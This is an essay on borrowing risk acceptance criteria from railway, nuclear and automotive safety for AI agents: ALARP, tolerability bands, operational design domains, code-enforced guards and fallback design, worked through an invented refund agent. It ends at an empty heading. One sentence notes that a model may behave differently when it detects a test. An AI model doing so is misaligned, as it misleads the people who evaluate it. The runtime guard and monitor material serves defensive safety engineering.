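# Risk acceptance principles from safety engineering applied to AI agents

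## What a risk acceptance criterion is

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding whether a system's remaining risk is low enough to accept. Railways, aircraft makers, nuclear operators, makers of medical devices and developers of automated cars all work under such rules because they can't remove every risk and must decide when to stop trying. Companies that deploy AI agents face the same decision. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change something outside itself. For example, it may look up an order, pay out a refund or edit a customer's record. A company that has tested its agent knows that it will sometimes fail, and roughly how, and somebody must decide before release whether that risk is acceptable.

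Further testing and training alone do not answer that question. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, treats it as a question of when to stop reducing risk. Resources run out, removing all risk is nearly always impracticable, and the acceptance criterion marks the level at which the effort ends. *Acceptable Misalignment*, an AI ethics paper by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about robots that keep learning in use. It argues that nobody can fully align such a robot with human values, because people disagree about the values, the values change, and designers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. Setting a criterion for an ordinary business agent does not require so strong a claim, but the paper's other point applies directly. A system very close to full alignment may still learn something unacceptable, so "as aligned as possible" gives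 a designer no standard for release.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance they have to avoid or limit the harm. A wrong payment that the bank can recall within a day carries less risk than one it cannot recall, even if the agent makes both equally often.

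Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and warn that "safe" covers only the hazards somebody has recognised. They prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, calling an AI agent "safe" conveys very little until its maker states which harms could occur, how often and to whom.

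The definition of harm needs to be wider for office work. A £40 loss only loosely counts as damage to property, and emailing a customer's address to a stranger injures nobody. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) notes that some discussions of AI safety include privacy, discrimination and misinformation, and asks engineers to consider such harms systematically whether or not they classify them as safety issues. For an agent that works with customer accounts, harm has to include financial loss and disclosure of personal data.

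Where to place the hazard is partly a choice. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the storage of a flammable substance as the hazard, though one could argue that the true hazard lies in the substance's properties. It starts from the storage because the owner can change that by keeping less of the substance, using better containers, or doing without it. Similarly, it is more useful to describe an agent's hazard as "the agent can pay out money without a second check" than as "the model can misread a message", which is true but doesn't suggest a particular remedy. The first description points to a guard, a separate, simpler component that checks or blocks an agent's action before it takes effect.

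Multiplying severity by likelihood works as long as both are finite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which deals with safety arguments for the most capable AI models, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. It turns to the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, but this probably doesn't solve the problem, because an infinite harm would justify any precaution, however expensive. The harm from an agent that handles refunds is finite, so its risks can be put in a table of severity and likelihood.

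### The refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer with 500,000 customers uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent has one million conversations a year. Each year it makes 5,000 wrong refunds, costing £40 each, and 10 times discloses one customer's data to another customer, which the retailer values at £5,000 a case. Once in 50 years, a faulty update corrupts 50,000 accounts, costing £20 each. Human staff with the same workload would make 10,000 wrong refunds and 2 disclosures a year, and they have no equivalent of the faulty update.

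| Invented figures | Agent, cases a year | Staff, cases a year | Loss per case | Agent, expected loss a year | Staff, expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 5,000 | 10,000 | £40 | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Disclosure of one customer's data to another | 10 | 2 | £5,000 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Faulty update that corrupts 50,000 accounts | 1 in 50 years | none | £1,000,000 | £20,000 | £0 |
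| Total | | | | £270,000 | £410,000 |

The £20,000 in the third row is an expected loss, averaged over many years. The retailer will lose nothing to faulty updates in most years and a million pounds in a bad one. Haugen and Rausand make the same point about accident costs in general, and conclude that a decision may have to take account of the largest loss as well as the expected one.

Safety engineers also measure risk in two ways, depending on who bears it. Individual risk is the chance per year that one particular exposed person comes to harm. With 10 disclosures a year among 500,000 customers, a customer's average chance of having data disclosed is 1 in 50,000 a year. A customer who shares a common name with hundreds of others presumably runs a higher risk of a mix-up. Because risk varies between people in this way, HSE (2025) considers individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest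 risk. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) reports that some oil operators on the Norwegian continental shelf do the same, requiring that the risk of death for the most exposed member of the public not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year.

Societal risk is the chance per year of events that harm many people at once. The refund agent's only societal risk is the faulty update, which has a 1 in 50 chance each year of affecting 50,000 customers. Since that is a tenth of all customers, the update also gives each customer an individual risk of 1 in 500 a year. An agent that corrupted 1,000 separate accounts every year, one at a time, would give each customer the same individual risk. The two agents would score the same against a limit on individual risk, although the retailer could repair three accounts a day as routine and might not survive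 50,000 in one morning. Regulators therefore write separate criteria for large events. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 years (reproduced in Haugen and Rausand). Engineers often draw such limits as F-N curves, which plot frequency against the number of people harmed.

### Four families of criteria

The rules in use fall into four families. An absolute limit caps risk, whatever the benefits of the activity. A reduction rule requires the operator to keep adding precautions until further effort would be unreasonable. A comparison rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one, called the reference system. A rigour rule requires more careful specification, design and testing the worse a failure could be. It suits systematic failures, which recur whenever their trigger recurs, better than random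 failures from wear or chance.

There are other ways to classify these criteria. HSE uses three "pure" criteria: equity, which in practice means a limit that protects every individual; utility, which weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit; and technology, which accepts a risk once state-of-the-art controls are in place. Haugen and Rausand trace the technology criterion to an assumption that risks people already accept will stay acceptable. Comparison rules rest on the same assumption. The European Commission's 2013 regulation on railway risk allows three routes to acceptance: codes of practice, comparison with similar parts of the railway, and an explicit estimate of the risk.

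HSE judged each of its pure criteria inadequate as a universal rule. Limits can lead analysts to assume unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk and ignores the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A demand for the best available technology ignores cost; taken literally, it would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, adds that acceptance criteria generally do little to stimulate improvement, and that a weak criterion is the right choice from a business perspective. The second point is relevant wherever a company writes its own criteria.

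Whether the refund agent is acceptable depends on the rule. It beats the staff on total expected loss, by £270,000 to £410,000, but is five times worse on disclosures alone. A ceiling of one bulk event per century would rule it out. An assessor applying a rigour rule would disregard the yearly totals and examine how the retailer writes and checks its updates.

### The criterion and the evidence

Railway law distinguishes a risk acceptance criterion from the evidence that a system meets it. The European Commission's regulation (2013) defines risk acceptance criteria as the terms on which people judge a specific risk. It separately defines the independent assessment body, which judges from evidence whether a system fulfils its safety requirements. ERA's *Risk acceptance criteria*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways, adds that a risk which meets the criteria needs no immediate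 action to reduce it further. The word "immediate" allows the decision to be revised later, and ISO/IEC likewise call for a review of the tolerable level when technology or knowledge advances.

Haugen and Rausand cite a Norwegian standard, NS 5814, which requires the criteria to be set before the risk analysis begins. Otherwise, a company could always look at its results first and then choose criteria that they meet.

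Showing that an agent meets a limit is usually harder than setting the limit. Suppose the retailer allows one disclosure per 100,000 conversations. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, testers need about 300,000 independent test conversations without a disclosure, because an agent exactly at the limit would get through that many without one only 5% of the time. Those tests could take months. If testers ran only 1,000 conversations and saw no disclosures, the result would still be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 330.

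According to Knochenhauer and colleagues, probabilistic models of nuclear plants contain so many uncertainties that operators have trouble demonstrating compliance with a numerical criterion, and regulators usually avoid applying one strictly. The calculated risk also tends to rise over the years as analysts extend the scope of the model, add detail and revise the operating data, so it can approach the limit even when the plant has not become less safe.

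In AI, the criterion is often missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of the most capable models mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds stand in for risk but do not express how likely or severe the harm is. The refund agent's ability to pay out £500 is a capability, but the retailer cannot infer from it how often the money will go to the wrong person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 4% for setting a risk tolerance, found no acceptance criteria at all for misalignment, and called for a stated maximum risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. The provider argued in its defence that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. That is a fair description of the evidence,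 but it does not excuse the lack of a criterion, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it wrote that level down.

### What frequency-based criteria assume

Most limits and comparisons come down to a frequency, such as deaths per year or failures per flight hour. Reduction rules generally need one as well, to work out what a precaution would buy. Rigour rules depend on frequencies much less. A frequency is a sound basis for acceptance only under five assumptions:

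- The exposure has a defined size. Aviation counts flight hours and the nuclear industry counts plant-years. The refund agent's 10 disclosures come from one million conversations about refunds, and if the retailer later lets the agent change delivery addresses or write to suppliers, the old count no longer measures what customers face.
- The hazards are known. Nobody can estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues raise this against safety cases, the structured arguments that many industries use to justify putting a system into service: a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. Habli sees particular trouble in general-purpose models, whose developers often avoid stating a purpose from which an engineer could derive the hazards.
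- The system stays as it was when the company measured it. A new model version, a new tool or a rewritten instruction can each change the failure rate overnight.
- The tests resemble use. Employees who play at being customers write clear messages and have real order numbers to hand. Actual customers attach the wrong receipt and change their story halfway, and a model may also behave differently when it picks up signs of a test.
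- The causes of failure do not respond to the defence. Corrosion does not look for the pipe that the inspector skipped. A fraudster who discovers that the agent accepts edited screenshots will send more of them, tell others, and try something else on the day the retailer blocks it. Habli draws the line by intent, and counts unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. The refund agent's 5,000 wrong refunds could contain both, and only the accidental ones have a rate that stays put when the retailer improves its checks.

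## Defining where and how an agent may operate

An agent's failure rate depends on its workload. In the invented example, the refund agent makes 5,000 wrong refunds in a million conversations, or one in 200. Suppose 900,000 of those conversations concern a single item and account for 2,000 of the errors, while the other 100,000 concern orders with several items and account for 3,000. The error rate is then one in 450 for single-item conversations and about one in 33 for multi-item ones. If the retailer starts selling more bundles and the share of multi-item conversations doubles, the agent will make nearly 7,800 wrong refunds a year with the same model.

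Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly criticizes most AI audits for assessing a system's general properties without stating its conditions of use. Khlaaf argues that this makes the risk of general-purpose models impossible to evaluate, because they have too many possible applications. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf takes a remedy from automated driving.

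### How automated driving states its conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that a system is designed for and approved to operate in. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document on the levels of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it with a note on typical restrictions, which cover environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

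The domain is defined for each driving feature rather than for the whole car, so one car could have two features with different domains. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) gives the examples of a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself only in dense traffic on access-controlled freeways, and a feature that works only inside a marked-out city centre.

ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, provides a taxonomy for describing such domains. It arranges their attributes in a tree, under scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that domains are too complex for tree-like structures and need a description that also captures how their elements relate. For example, heavy rain and a fast road may each be acceptable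 alone but not together. The paper adds that nobody can list every driving situation, so a domain has to draw boundaries around situations.

The University of Warwick (2024) reports that aviation and shipping have also widely adopted ODDs. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a German specification for rail and recommends ODDs for every use of AI. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Europe's aviation safety agency already applies the term to any AI-based system. Writing an ODD for an office agent is therefore less of a departure from existing practice than it may seem.

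A boundary is of little use unless crossing it triggers a response. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) takes three duties from ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards arising without any component failure: defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and triggering a safe fallback. In J3016, the fallback begins when the system leaves its domain or a failure affects the driving. Either a human takes over driving, or the human or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system may need a human to perform the fallback, but a Level 4 system must be able to perform it without one.

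It is less clear how good the stopped state must be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a criticism of J3016 that uses the example of a car that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can no longer tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear, so the best it can do is stop in a live lane. Because a working system would have reached the shoulder, the essay proposes a second standard, the "expected" condition, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the driving system's own limitations. A car that misses the expected condition has failed, even if stopping in the lane was its best option. Without this second standard, a car that can only ever stop in its lane would, by definition, always achieve its minimal risk condition.

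### A domain for the refund agent

Khlaaf's version for AI in general has five categories: the application, the users, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as disability, and assets. Assessors work through combinations of these and ask what could go wrong in each. This works well for finding hazards, but it does not produce a boundary that software can check during a conversation.

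*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to defining an operating domain for language-model agents. It includes the physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions used for driving, and adds governance (who may authorise what, and where) and social norms such as privacy. The agent may act only inside this domain, where an "autonomy envelope" limits how freely it acts by setting its level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and the longest it may run before a checkpoint. The worked example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms. For an agent with no body, most of the physical dimension does not apply, and permissions need much more detail.

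A domain for the refund agent could have seven attributes. All the limits in this table are invented.

| Attribute | Limit for the refund agent | Exit check |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | Refunds for lost, returned or damaged goods; no injury claims or legal disputes | A second model classifies each message |
| Tools and permissions | Read an order, cancel a replacement parcel, pay a refund, update the refund status on an account, send a message | The agent has no other tools |
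| Data reachable | Orders from the past 12 months by the identified customer | Code restricts every query to one customer number |
| Users and languages | Customers identified by name and order number, writing in English | Code compares the details; a language detector reads the text |
| Transaction limits | £200 a refund; £500 per customer in 30 days | The payment service refuses larger sums |
| Length of run | 15 tool calls | Code counts them |
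| Model and prompt version | The exact pair that the retailer tested | Code compares version numbers before each conversation |

The limit on data does not eliminate the agent's 10 disclosures a year. Code can confine the agent to one customer's orders, but if the identification step picks the wrong John Smith, the agent will still have access to the wrong customer's orders. The cap on tool calls is there because errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its cycle of observing and acting, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out. Under the last row, changing to any new model takes the agent outside the domain. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require the probabilities in their guarantees to be estimated again when the model changes, although the structure of the guarantees stays the same.

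### Which limits code can enforce

Most of the limits in the table can be enforced without a language model's judgement. A payment service, for example, can refuse a £201 payment by comparing the amount with the limit. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a fixed range of tasks and found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks that take little computation, mostly validation of the agent's tool calls. One rule forbids an airline's agent to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, but an agent could break it because the rule appeared only in the prompt.

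Better models make fewer of these errors. On one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models have probably reduced it further, but a retailer that wants to rule out a £5,000 refund needs a check that holds whatever the model does. With the checks in place, task completion stayed level or improved. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked action gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a permitted alternative. However, an agent refused a £300 refund may instead pay £150 twice. The £500 monthly limit bounds the total, but to stop the split payment the retailer would have to apply the £200 limit to the total refunded on an order as well as to each refund.

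These results come from benchmarks that state checkable rules, which a company must write down before it can enforce them in code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found that 85% lack such rules, either because they state no requirements or because they give goals such as refusing "unsafe" requests without defining "unsafe".

Task type is the difficult row to check in code. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that the water scalded her daughter. The order was for £35, it was placed last month, and the message is in English, so everything is inside the limits, but the conversation has become an injury claim. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* considers it feasible to detect inputs outside a domain, and compares the task to watching for data drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs. That seems right for quantities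 such as price or message length, but meaning has no comparable scale. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as a system strays from its assumptions. This requires a measure of distance between behaviours, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet built one for the range of meanings that language models handle.

An input can also be inside the domain and still be unlike anything in the tests. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, observes that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system do not always match the data boundaries that matter to its learned component. For example, a system-level requirement that messages be in English still admits one dictated in dialect on a bus. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes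 that a trained model only approximates its domain, so parts of the domain remain poorly covered.

A second model can classify messages, as the table proposes, but someone must then show that the classifier works. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural detectors from its method because a learned detector would need another ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, find the same problem with guards in general, which often cannot perceive the context without AI. Relying on the agent to report that it has left the ODD is probably weaker still, because whatever made it misread the message may also make it misjudge the boundary.

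Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the million conversations each year fall outside the permitted task types, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The agent would then handle 100 conversations outside its domain undetected, and staff would receive about 20,900 handovers, of which only 900 were necessary. A more sensitive classifier would miss fewer injury claims but send staff more ordinary refunds.

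### When stopping does harm

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises designers in high-stakes fields to prefer an agent that asks for clarification or abstains over one that is confidently wrong. This is sound advice before the agent has acted, but stopping partway through a task can itself cause harm.

Suppose a customer's kettle never arrived. The customer accepted a replacement but now wants a refund instead. The agent has to cancel the replacement, pay the refund and record the payment on the account. If it stops after the cancellation, the customer has neither kettle nor money. If it stops after the payment, staff will see no record of the refund and may pay it again. Because some of these steps are hard to reverse, the safe state depends on how far the agent has got.

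The fallback therefore needs to be designed as carefully as the task. For the refund agent, the fallback is code that blocks any new payment, then finishes or reverses the sequence already under way. It passes the conversation to a member of staff with a log of every completed tool call, and tells the customer when a person will reply. The model should not run this procedure, because the model may be what has failed. J3016 similarly assigns the last-resort controlled stop to the vehicle rather than to the automated driving system, which a catastrophic failure may have disabled.

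An agent often does not need to stop altogether. Bensalem and colleagues allow the fallback to restrict the plan or withdraw some permitted actions, so an agent that has lost its payment tool could still tell customers where their parcels are.

The distinction between attainable and expected conditions applies well to AI agents. Without it, a vendor whose agent ends the chat at every difficulty could claim a perfect record of safe fallbacks. The expected condition for a refund is that the retailer has either paid and recorded it, or not paid it and assigned a person to the case. An agent that leaves the customer with an unresponsive chat has failed, even if no money was lost. Meeting the expected condition also requires staff. The 20,900 handovers in the invented example come to about 57 a day, and if nobody works at night, the most the fallback can do at 3 a.m. is tell the customer truthfully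 that a person will take up the case in the morning.

### Very narrow domains

Bloomfield and Rushby propose to make the domains much smaller. They want a simple, conventionally engineered guard to back up any AI system, but such guards tend to intervene too often and too crudely, for example by braking hard. They would therefore use a set of guards, each for one narrow situation, or "micro-ODD". In slow traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, a guard should use cameras to monitor the road further ahead and control the speed. A detector recognises the current situation and selects the guard. The detector also needs assurance, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

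They draw these domains around what a guard can reliably detect and act on, so the boundaries need not match the usual categories of road. For refunds, this means sorting cases by the available evidence, not by what the customer writes. Before the agent pays, a guard can check the carrier's record to confirm that a parcel was lost, or a warehouse scan to confirm a return. Both checks read a database, which avoids the trouble with free text. A claim that goods arrived damaged rests on a photograph and the customer's account, with no independent record to settle it. The retailer would have to leave such claims to staff or accept a weaker guard that itself uses AI.

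Narrow domains also make hazards easier to foresee. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system does not need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, and that designers can remove that ability. Likewise, a refund agent that cannot change delivery addresses cannot redirect a parcel to a thief.

Restricting where an agent may operate makes it less useful. If the retailer withdrew the 100,000 multi-item conversations from the agent, it would remove 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong refunds. Staff would handle those conversations instead and, at their average rate of one error in 100, make 1,000 wrong refunds. Preventing the other 2,000 errors, at £40 each, would save £80,000 a year. At an invented £4 of staff time per conversation, the change would cost £400,000. The saving would be smaller if multi-item orders also confuse staff. Narrowing the agent's scope looks better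 where a single error costs thousands of pounds or cannot be undone.

Restricting the domain burdens some customers more than others. An English-only domain sends customers who use other languages to staff, perhaps after a longer wait, and Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics includes language. Each extra boundary also creates more handovers, since a customer who reports a lost parcel and a broken lamp in one message belongs in two micro-domains.

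Narrowing the permitted uses of a general-purpose agent removes most of the reason to have one. A coding agent with a command line and internet access is useful because it can do tasks that nobody listed in advance. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* asks designers to state what a system must do, where and how, but warns that a complete definition for a complex open world may be intractable. The owner of a coding agent can still limit its tools, spending and running time, but can specify little about the types of task it will do. A failure rate from testing then applies only to tasks like those in the tests.

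## Tolerability bands and reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

Most British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" and sets no numerical limit. Regulators usually call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) framework combines it with absolute limits on individual risk.

The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), when it considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. In a passage that HSE still quotes to its inspectors, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". He said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could leave the roof and sides unsecured only by showing that this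 sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

### Three bands and their limits

The bands came from nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised it in 1992, after a second inquiry at Hinkley Point. HSE used "tolerable" to mean that people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit, trusting that somebody controls it and will reduce it further when possible, whereas accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to workplace hazards in general.

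| Band | Workers: chance of death per person per year | Public: chance of death per person per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it |
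| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain precautions, and add any that are reasonably practicable |

HSE based these limits on risks that people in Britain were already used to, rather than on a theory of how much risk is right. A 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year was about the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The limit of 1 in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which few people change their behaviour to avoid.

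Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed tighter figures. HSE adopted his limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. It declined to adopt his figure of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker as a standard, because the average depends on whether the operator counts temporary and contract staff. The refund agent's average disclosure risk of 1 in 50,000 has the same weakness, because the retailer could halve it by keeping another 500,000 dormant accounts.

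HSE acknowledges that the upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is accepted. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, which is well inside the tolerable band. A risk below the lower limit can still lead to enforcement. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's figures. HSE still took enforcement action where landlords had avoided cheap safety checks, because their tenants ran a much higher risk than average and the public cared about it.

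### From good practice to gross disproportion

In the middle band, the operator has to show that it has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE starts with good practice, which it finds in approved codes, official guidance and recognised standards. It expects these precautions as a minimum whatever the risk estimate, because it assumes that somebody weighed cost against risk when the practice was adopted. For example, a machine needs its guard even if people use it for only five minutes a day. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. HSE also warns that what a whole industry does is not necessarily good practice.

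The operator then has to explain what more it could do and why it has not done it. For each further measure, it compares the sacrifice with the reduction in risk. The cost includes installation, maintenance and lost production, minus any savings, but not the extra price of a deluxe version. HSE ignores whether the operator can afford the measure, since otherwise a struggling company could run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. If several options are reasonably practicable, the operator must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

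The benefits of the measure are the deaths, injuries and illnesses it would prevent. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives values, in 2003 prices, of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, £20,500 for a serious injury and £300 for a slight one. The first figure scales up what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and is not the value of anybody's life. At £1 million per death, cutting a person's risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to that person.

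An operator may refuse a measure only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for this factor, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports the figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance on major industrial hazards, used at least 1 or 2 near the broadly acceptable band and at least 10 at the unacceptable limit. Its companion document, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, also withdrawn, said it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise in between.

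The checklist uses the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, eliminating that explosion is worth £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. This seems little for 20 lives because the explosion is very unlikely. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about £930,000. HSE therefore expects operators to test how much the result depends on uncertain inputs. If those inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost of less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse a safety measure.

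*ALARP—What does it really mean?* addresses an economic objection to the gross disproportion test. Conventional cost-benefit analysis approves a safety measure only if the benefit at least equals the cost, but this test can require measures that cost much more than they are worth, and the extra money might prevent more harm elsewhere. HSE replies that the bias favours safety and partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This is a better argument for a disproportion factor of 2 or 3 than for 10, unless the estimates are very poor.

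The test's legal basis is also disputed. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a trade article, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. In 2011 a judgment in the UK's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025). In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed replacing the test with one of what is proportionate. Nail's law firm had lobbied for almost the same wording. In March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). But Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation,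 which suggests the phrase will survive in some form. A company that borrows the test for its AI agents should probably treat the factor as a policy choice it has to defend.

### An identity check for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer could add an identity check that sends each customer a one-time code before the agent opens an order. In this invented example, the check costs £60,000 a year and prevents 9 of the 10 yearly disclosures, a benefit of £45,000 at £5,000 each. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the retailer would reject the check because its cost exceeds its benefit by £15,000. With a factor of 3, the retailer must be willing to spend up to £135,000 for the same benefit, so it has to install the check.

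Small changes in the inputs can reverse either verdict. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Net cost a year | Benefit a year | Cost ÷ benefit | Plain cost-benefit | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | £60,000 | £45,000 | 1.3 | Reject | Require |
| A disclosure costs £1,500, not £5,000 | £60,000 | £13,500 | 4.4 | Reject | Reject |
| The check also stops 500 wrong refunds | £40,000 | £45,000 | 0.9 | Accept | Require |
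| A retailer a tenth of the size, same cost | £60,000 | £4,500 | 13.3 | Reject | Reject |

The second row shows that the result depends heavily on the price assigned to a disclosure. HSE publishes its prices for death and injury, but here the retailer chooses the price and also pays for the check. It could therefore avoid the expense by putting a lower value on its customers' privacy. An outside body, or at least somebody without a stake in the budget, should set the price.

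In the third row, the 500 wrong refunds would have cost the retailer £20,000. HSE subtracts an operator's own savings from the cost of a measure and applies the disproportion factor only to the harm prevented. This distinction is useful for business agents because their failures often harm the company and its customers to different degrees. The retailer may risk its own £40 on a refund, but the factor is meant to protect the customer whose address goes to a stranger.

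The small retailer has no duty to add the check because the software costs the same however few customers the retailer has. HSE disregards a company's ability to pay, but a measure with a fixed cost still looks worse where fewer people benefit. If a vendor built the check once for ten such retailers at the same £60,000, the ratio would return to 1.3. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to the vendor as well as to each company that uses the agent. Conversely, ORR, Britain's rail regulator, does not let an operator refuse a precaution that is proportionate for one piece of equipment merely because the operator owns many similar pieces and the total bill is large.

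HSE's accounting also leaves out costs that fall on anyone other than the operator. A guard on a factory machine places little burden on the public, but an identity check that takes 20 seconds in each of a million conversations a year would use about 5,600 hours of customers' time, none of which the calculation would include.

### Reverse ALARP

Reverse ALARP uses the same arithmetic to justify removing a precaution. For example, a year after installing the identity check, a manager notices that it costs £60,000 and prevents £45,000 of harm, and proposes to switch it off. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), the offshore oil and gas industry's guidance, has a section on avoiding this. HSE allows an operator to relax a control when circumstances change, provided the remaining risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. Its guidance on major hazards described such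 cases as exceptional and gave the example of new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought.

A better model could be evidence of that sort. Suppose the retailer switches the refund agent to a new model that would make only 2 disclosures a year without the check. The check would then prevent 1.8 disclosures a year, a benefit worth £9,000, but would cost nearly seven times as much. With a factor of 3, the retailer could reasonably argue for removing the check. That argument would fail if such checks had become good practice by then, because HSE does not let cost-benefit analysis override good practice.

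It is hard to know whether the new model is better, because a year without disclosures while the check is running may only show that the check works. The retailer would have to test the model with the check switched off, using invented customers. It would need about 1.5 million independent test conversations with no disclosures to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2 in a million, which is more conversations than the agent handles in a year.

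### Bands for harms other than death

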